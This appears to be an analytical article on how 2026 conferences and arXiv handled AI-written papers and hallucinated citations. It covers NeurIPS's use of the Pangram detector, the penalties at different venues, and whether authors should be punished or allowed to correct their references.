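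The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, for papers that argue for a point of view, had a stricter rule on AI than the main track. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves, with AI limited to copy-editing or similarly minor changes, and declare how they had used it. The chairs enforced the rule with Pangram, the AI-text detector.

Pangram splits a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. Passages are normally 250 to 350 words. NeurIPS worried that a small amount of AI text could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. They then combined the scores with other evidence.

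| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of the 969 submissions, and their authors normally had no right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule.

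More than half of the rejections (101 of 178) depended on something besides a score of 90%. A paper that scored 85% could lose its chance of an appeal because one of its authors had a different paper rejected, even if the co-authors hadn't worked on that paper.

The chairs tested Pangram before relying on it. All 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored below 50%. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 submissions. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 edit ten human-written passages in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted edits. Ten passages are too few to rule out a sizeable error rate, though a paper needs many flagged passages to get a high score.

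### Why is a missing work better evidence than a style score?

Anyone can check a flagged citation by repeating the search for its source, so nobody has to trust the software that flagged it. The search can miss an obscure work, but an author wrongly accused of inventing a source can disprove the accusation by producing a copy.

No comparable check can show who wrote a paragraph. A detector estimates this from the wording, and the result depends on its settings. When the chairs reduced the passage length from about 300 words to 100, the share of the same papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and there is no way to look up which figure is closer to the truth.

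The chairs therefore required authors who appealed to show how they had written the paper, by supplying a version history with a draft from before any AI editing, one from just after the heaviest editing, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes. An honest author who had saved over old drafts would have found this difficult, but the chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence.

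The chairs admit that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly "are often indistinguishable" from those who break the rule. They argue that authors should carry this burden because AI-written text leaves reviewers to work out whether anyone has checked it. They also chose thresholds meant to keep false accusations rare and published the rule in advance. These are good reasons to have the rule, but a score of 92% still does not prove that someone broke it. The authors with the highest scores were certain to be penalized, yet the chairs gave them no ordinary way to contest the result.

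If a cited work doesn't exist, the reference is false, but that doesn't establish whether an LLM, a faulty database or a person produced it. ACL's rule applies whatever the cause, while arXiv's ban is for failing to check an LLM's output. An author who copied the wrong title for AugMix from OpenReview's "cite" button would therefore have a good case for appealing against an arXiv ban, but probably not against a rejection under ACL's rule.

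### How do the responses compare?

| Venue | What counts | Who decides | Penalty | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | A hallucinated reference | At least three people look at each flagged paper | Desk rejection | Unknown share of 779 desk rejections |
| ACL 2026 | A nonexistent work in the camera-ready version | Program chairs and senior area chairs | Desk rejection after acceptance | Over 100 papers |
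| arXiv, from May 2026 | Proof of unchecked LLM output | A moderator, then a section chair | One-year ban, then often a peer-review requirement | No published count |
| EMNLP 2026 | One nonexistent title, or three badly wrong author lists | Area chairs or more senior organisers | Desk rejection, with possible limits on future papers | 258 papers |
| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Area chairs or more senior organisers | Possible desk rejection and exclusion from two editions | Not yet known |
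| NeurIPS 2026, main track | A hallucinated citation | Not specified | Not specified | None announced |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | A high Pangram score | Track chairs | Desk rejection | 178 papers, and 123 asked for evidence |

### Should conferences punish or correct?

A strict rule gives authors a reason to check their references, and a confirmed false reference is an unusually clear basis for a penalty. But it also penalizes some honest mistakes. Earlier audits suggest that at most 0.3% to 0.9% of papers contained an untraceable reference before the recent rise. If these were all human errors, rejecting every paper with one would have removed 16 to 47 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, even with no LLM use and no mistakes by the checkers.

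Conferences could avoid most of this harm by letting authors correct their references before review. The organisers would run the software at submission, send each team its flagged references, and allow a few days for corrections. Authors could then clear up a false alarm in a few minutes instead of having their paper rejected. The organisers would also have much less work, because each team would check its own paper. GPTZero's ICLR scan flagged 30% of papers, and the same share at NeurIPS 2025 would have been about 6,500 submissions.

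The main argument against letting authors correct invented citations is that it rewards carelessness. Authors could leave the checking to the conference, and they could replace an invented paper with a real one they hadn't read. Strict rules don't solve the second problem either, because checking that a paper exists doesn't show whether the author read it. It is easier to stop authors from relying on the conference's checks. A conference can allow corrections first and then punish authors who keep a nonexistent reference after a specific warning, since they can hardly call it an honest mistake.

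When conferences check references matters as much as how severely they penalize fake ones. ACL checked after reviewers had read the papers and authors had prepared their final versions, so each rejection wasted more work than an early one would have. An early check would still miss references that authors add after acceptance, so conferences would need a second check for those. If a paper had passed the first check, correcting it at that point seems more proportionate than rejecting it.

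Shared penalties are hardest to justify for junior co-authors. EMNLP's 258 rejected papers had about 4.5 authors each, and usually only one or two people handle a paper's references. Making everyone responsible encourages co-authors to check each other's work and stops senior authors from blaming a student. But a student may have only one paper under review and little power to insist on a check. A one-year arXiv ban could be especially damaging in machine learning, where, Richardson points out, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status.

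The burden also falls unevenly. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in papers by small teams and less established authors, some of whom may never have learned how to check a reference list. EMNLP's decision to seek further restrictions only for authors with several rejected papers is a sensible compromise, because it separates repeated carelessness from a single lapse without requiring anyone to prove intent.

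### Have the rules changed behaviour?

There is little evidence so far that these policies have deterred authors from submitting hallucinated citations. EMNLP 2026 announced its policy before authors submitted their papers and still rejected 258, so the warning did not deter everyone, though it may have deterred some. Sakai and colleagues found hallucinated citations in 3.7% of EMNLP papers from 2025, and 258 papers would be 3.7% of about 7,000 submissions. If EMNLP 2026 received more than that, its rate was lower than the 2025 rate. But Sakai and colleagues examined accepted papers, used different criteria and checked only some of the references, so the comparison would not be fair even with an exact submission count.

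ACL's count has the same weakness. Sakai and colleagues found 86 affected papers at ACL 2025, including its workshops, compared with over 100 at ACL 2026. But the two checks used different methods, and the total number of papers may also have changed.

arXiv's submissions have kept growing since the ban. It received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, and 40,363 in September, according to Gault. In October, the first month of the new limit, it received 42,000, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). So neither measure has reduced the overall volume, though the total might have grown faster without them. The number of submissions also reveals nothing about how many contain false references, because authors may be posting more papers and checking them more carefully.

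Repeating the audit by Zhao and colleagues on papers posted after May 2026 would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published such an audit yet. Even a clear fall in the rate would not prove that the penalties worked, because newer models with search tools invent far fewer references than the models authors used in 2025. Comparing venues that check references with similar venues that do not would help separate the two effects, since authors at both have access to the same models.
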